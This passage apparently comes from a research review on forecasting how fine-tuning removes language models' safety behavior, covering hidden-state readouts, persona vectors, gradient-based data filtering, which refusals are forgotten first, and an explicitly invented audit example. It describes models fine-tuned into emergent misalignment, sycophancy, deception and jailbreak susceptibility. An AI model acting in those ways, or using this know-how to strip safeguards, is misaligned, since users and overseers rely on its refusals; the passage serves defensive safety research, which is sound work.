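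The extra harmful tokens could likewise be a trace of past training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an AI agent that identified what a model had been fine-tuned on from differences in its hidden states. The agent could do this even when the model was compared with a base model without chat training. A readout can therefore reveal a model's past training without measuring how the model will respond to new data.

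To test for a closer link, Yang and colleagues describe a regression across the eight kinds of harm in each of nine training runs. It would show whether the kinds with the largest differences in hidden states also have the largest extra rise after 200 and 400 examples, but the paper reports no coefficient or other result. The test could be informative because the differences vary by kind of harm. In the 7B model, the copy with earlier harmful training had more harmful tokens for self-harm but fewer for hacking and hate. If the readout forecasts susceptibility, that copy should not have been more fragile on hacking and hate.

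Even with a strong result, an auditor would have trouble using the measure on a model from an unknown source. The measure compares a model with a twin that has a different history, and the auditor would have no twin to compare.

### Good behavior as a forecast

A model's behavior before fine-tuning has not reliably predicted the loss of safety, though it is easier to measure than hidden states. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining data differed in what it said about AI. Before fine-tuning, some gave far fewer misaligned answers than others, but all four showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

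Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested starting behavior as a predictor on a larger scale. They fine-tuned 17 models on datasets of 1,000 examples and checked for increases in 16 kinds of failure, such as sycophancy, deception and compliance with dangerous requests. A model's rate of bad answers before fine-tuning predicted an increase with an AUROC of 0.410, which is worse than chance, possibly because a model that already gives many bad answers has less room to get worse.

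Model size was more informative in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, where its correlation with the severity of emergent misalignment was 0.67 across 12 open models. But a forecast based on the model alone leaves out the training recipe. In the same study, lowering the learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment in closed models while preserving 97.7% of task performance.

### Forecasts from reading the data

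In Chen, Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model or the kind of failure did. Their own forecaster therefore concentrates on the data. It combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

p(failure increases) = σ(*w*₀ + *w*₁*α* + *w*₂*γ* + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*b*)

Here *α* is how often this kind of failure increased in earlier fine-tuning runs, and *γ* is a language model's rating of how consistently the dataset pushes toward that failure. *B* is the highest such rating for any of the 16 failures, and *b* is the target model's rate of bad answers before fine-tuning. The regression relies mostly on *B*. A dataset that pushes hard toward one kind of bad behavior tends to increase others as well.

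Chen, Lee and colleagues fitted the weights on 12 weaker models and tested the forecasts on five stronger models and new datasets, where they reached an AUROC of 0.801. Leading language models that made predictions only from reading the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own behavior scored 0.448.

This forecast was made before training and tested on unseen models, and it uses no hidden states. Hidden states might still improve it. Chen, Lee and colleagues mention two recent methods that use them, but did not compare against either. The forecasts also may not hold outside the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove suspect training examples, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

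Every dataset had 1,000 examples, so the forecaster could not learn how the number of examples affects the loss of safety. The closest test of this replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the ordinary conversations in a dataset with sycophantic ones. Failures became only slightly more common as the share rose, which suggests that most of the observed failures needed no more than 100 sycophantic examples.

### Projecting data onto a trait

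Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in hidden-state space for character traits, such as sycophancy or malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to extract one automatically from a short description of the trait. Projecting the hidden state at the end of a prompt onto the vector predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its answer.

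The same vector can screen training data. For each prompt *x*ᵢ, the method compares the training answer *y*ᵢ with the answer *y*ᵢ′ that the model would have given itself:

projection difference = (1/*n*) Σ [ *h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *h*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ′) ] · *v*

Here *h* is the average hidden state over the answer, and *v* is the persona vector. Suppose the training answers average 3.0 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 0.5. The difference of 2.5 is a sign that training will push the model toward sycophancy. For a second dataset with an average of 0.6, the difference would be only 0.1. According to the textbook, this measurement can catch harmful examples that ordinary content filters miss.

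*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that shifted further along an "evil" direction during fine-tuning expressed that trait more strongly afterward. Data written in an evil character produced larger shifts than data with incorrect advice. The shifts were measured by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base, so this result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the trait can be forecast before fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, cites separate work in which signals available before fine-tuning predicted the resulting model's alignment.

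Of the methods that use training data, this one is closest to the geometric view, because it assumes that training moves a model along directions that are already readable. But the direction is the same for every dataset, so the forecasts differ only because the data differ. Good forecasts would show that the direction matters in training, but not that more readable traits need fewer examples.

The formula also takes an average, so ten examples and 10,000 similar ones get the same score. The score can indicate which way a dataset shifts the model and how strongly the average example does so, but not how many examples are enough. It is also unclear how far trait directions can be reused. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used persona vectors to map the traits of two models, but left open whether such a map applies to other models or still holds after fine-tuning.

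#### How far a trait spreads

Once a model has learned a trait from one kind of data, its behavior elsewhere is more predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and tested them in others. The rates in the two domains roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) = *a* + *b* Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained)

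where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. With *a* = −0.5 and *b* = 0.6, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for 31% of questions in the other domain. At 90% on medical questions, the other rate would be 61%.

Models from different families fell close to the same line for a given pair of domains. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line on all but one model and applied it to the remaining one, it typically explained 67% of the variance for unsafe answers and 94% for sycophancy. Changing the learning rate, the amount of data or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Restricting training to a few layers could change the slope. From medical to do-it-yourself advice, training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, while training only the last three gave 0.37.

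The method needs a measurement after fine-tuning in at least one domain, so it can only extend the results of a pilot run. It predicts how far a behavior spreads, but not how much training it takes to produce the behavior.

### Comparing gradients

A more direct way to predict what an example will do is to calculate how it would change the weights. For a small enough gradient step on example *z*, the loss on a target answer *t* changes by approximately

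Δloss(*t*) ≈ −*η* *g*(*z*) · *g*(*t*)

where *η* is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient of the loss. If the target is a harmful answer, training examples with a large dot product make that answer more likely.

In principle, this could predict the number of examples needed. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.001, so its loss is 6.9, and each training example lowers that loss by 0.1. Raising the probability to 0.5 would then take about 62 examples. This calculation assumes constant gradients, but gradients change during training.

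In *Follow the Gradient*, gradients distinguished insecure code from secure code with an AUROC of 0.865 in a Mistral model that had already become misaligned, but only 0.431 in the same model before fine-tuning. For a Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.604 after fine-tuning and 0.552 before. Gradients could help explain the misalignment after it had happened, but they would have given almost no warning of it.

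The signal did not always transfer between models either. The misaligned Mistral model's gradients still distinguished the two kinds of code when the target answers came from Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.832. With gradients from the misaligned Qwen model and target answers from Mistral, the AUROC was 0.247, so secure code usually got the higher score.

#### Filtering a million examples

The method did better as a filter for ordinary safety loss. The main obstacle was cost, since a gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. *Follow the Gradient* reduces each layer's gradient to a 32-by-32 matrix by random projection and keeps only its largest piece, *u**v*ᵀ. That leaves 64 numbers per layer, and the similarity of two examples becomes

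*s*(*z*, *t*) = Σ (*u*_z · *u*_t)(*v*_z · *v*_t)

summed over layers. The method uses only the last four blocks of the network. It processed 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight processors. Keeping one piece per layer loses little if gradients are low-rank, as Zhang and colleagues found for safety examples.

The researchers removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers, then fine-tuned several models on the rest. The table gives success rates for an attack that adds an optimized string to harmful prompts.

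| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Most similar 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

The gradients came from an unmodified Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, so this ranking did transfer to unseen models. It was also available before training, unlike the strong result for insecure code. But the outcome measured was resistance to a jailbreak, not the number of harmful examples a model can withstand.

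The ranking gives little indication of how much data to remove. For Llama 3.2 1B, removing 5%, 10% and 20% of the data lowered the attack success rate to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3%, but removing 40% raised it to 39.0%, slightly above the rate with no filtering. The filter may have begun to discard examples that support safety. Even at 20%, it removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets built for safety training, including some plain refusals.

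### Which refusals a model loses first

A forecast can also concern the safety data a model has already learned. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on safe answers to harmful requests. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks mixed with harmful examples, and checked repeatedly whether it still answered each of the original requests safely. For request *i*, they counted

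forgettingᵢ = number of checks at which the model answers harmfully, although it answered safely at the start

and called the request vulnerable if this number was above zero.

The model forgot roughly twice as many requests when 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful as when none was. Many of the same requests were vulnerable at every proportion of harmful examples and across three tasks. Qi and colleagues had seen a similar pattern between categories of harm.

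The finding suggests that vulnerability could be forecast without harmful fine-tuning. When Chen, Han and colleagues made small changes to the weights of the safety-trained model, the loss rose more on vulnerable requests than on others. They showed this only for groups they had already identified by a trial run, so it is unknown how well this measurement would predict vulnerability on its own.

The study attributes the unevenness to imbalanced safety training, since vulnerable requests were often of kinds that were rare in the training data. This fits the view that safety training covers some kinds of requests sparsely, but the study had no probes that could test a geometric explanation.

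Chen, Han and colleagues used the two groups to improve safety training, sampling more from whichever group the model was handling worse and adding small changes to the weights during training. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of a film-review task, some of which they replaced with harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful answers to new requests.

| Harmful examples among the 1,000 | Ordinary safety training | Balanced safety training |
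|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.1% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 32.9% | 20.0% |
| 200 | 38.8% | 25.3% |

The model with ordinary safety training needed fewer than 100 harmful examples to reach the 25% threshold, while the balanced one needed almost 200. So knowing which examples are vulnerable can help raise the number of harmful examples needed. At 100 examples, a version without the two groups reached 26.4%, which suggests that about half the improvement there came from the changes to the weights.

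A Qwen model trained using the groups found on Llama gave harmful answers 22.1% of the time after five passes of fine-tuning, compared with 33.1% after ordinary safety training. This is consistent with the same requests being vulnerable in both models, but the method was not tested on Qwen without the groups, so the changes to the weights could account for some of the difference.

### What each method can forecast

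The methods differ in what they require and in what they predict.

| Measurement | What it requires | What it predicts | Tested on unseen models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful words in hidden states | Access to the model and a twin with another history | Which twin loses more safety | No |
| Rating by a language model | The dataset and results from earlier fine-tuning | Whether a kind of failure increases | Yes, on five stronger models |
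| Projection onto a trait direction | Hidden states and the dataset | Direction and relative size of the change in a trait | Transfer of trait maps is an open question |
| Rate in the training domain | A model after fine-tuning | Size of the effect in other domains | Yes, leaving out one model at a time |
| Gradient similarity | The dataset and a set of unsafe answers | Which examples to remove | Yes, with gradients from a small model |
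| Forgetting in a trial run | A trial of harmful fine-tuning | Which safety examples a model forgets | Partly, from Llama to Qwen |

None of these measurements predicts how many examples it takes to remove a model's safety behavior. The best-tested ones analyze the fine-tuning dataset and do not measure representation geometry. Yang and colleagues' hidden-state readout does measure geometry, but the evidence linking it to susceptibility comes from pairs of models whose training histories could explain both the readout and the susceptibility.

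### An audit with a perfect ranking

Even a measurement that ranked models perfectly might not show a developer which ones are safe to offer. Suppose a company screens customers' training data and always catches datasets with more than 20 harmful examples. It wants to offer only models that need more than 20 such examples to reach an attack success rate of 50%. An auditor scores five models before fine-tuning, and the company later measures how many examples each one needs at two learning rates. All the figures are invented.

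| Model | Fragility score | Examples needed, low learning rate | Examples needed, high learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 400 | 40 |
| B | 0.4 | 350 | 35 |
| C | 0.6 | 300 | 9 |
| D | 0.8 | 60 | 8 |
| E | 1.0 | 50 | 7 |

The score ranks the models correctly in both columns, so its rank correlation with the count is −1. All five models are safe to offer at the low learning rate, but only A and B are at the high one. The score was measured before anyone chose a learning rate, so it can't show which case applies.

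Knowing the recipe would help, but the estimate could still be far off. Suppose the auditor already has the counts for A and E at the low learning rate and draws a straight line between them on a logarithmic scale. Model C lies halfway, so the estimate is √(400 × 50), or about 141 examples, but the true number is 300. At the high learning rate, the same method gives √(40 × 7), or about 17, but the true number is 9. The estimates are about half and nearly double the true numbers, even though the ranking is perfect in both cases.

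A forecast of how many examples it takes to remove refusals has to include the amount of data as a variable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a method that does this for capabilities. Researchers fine-tune small models on different amounts of task data and fit a curve to how the amount affects the point at which the capability appears. They then use the curve to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power will have the capability. A similar curve for refusals would have to relate a measurement taken before fine-tuning to the number of examples needed under a single fine-tuning recipe. It would also require enough models to test the curve on some that were not used to fit it.
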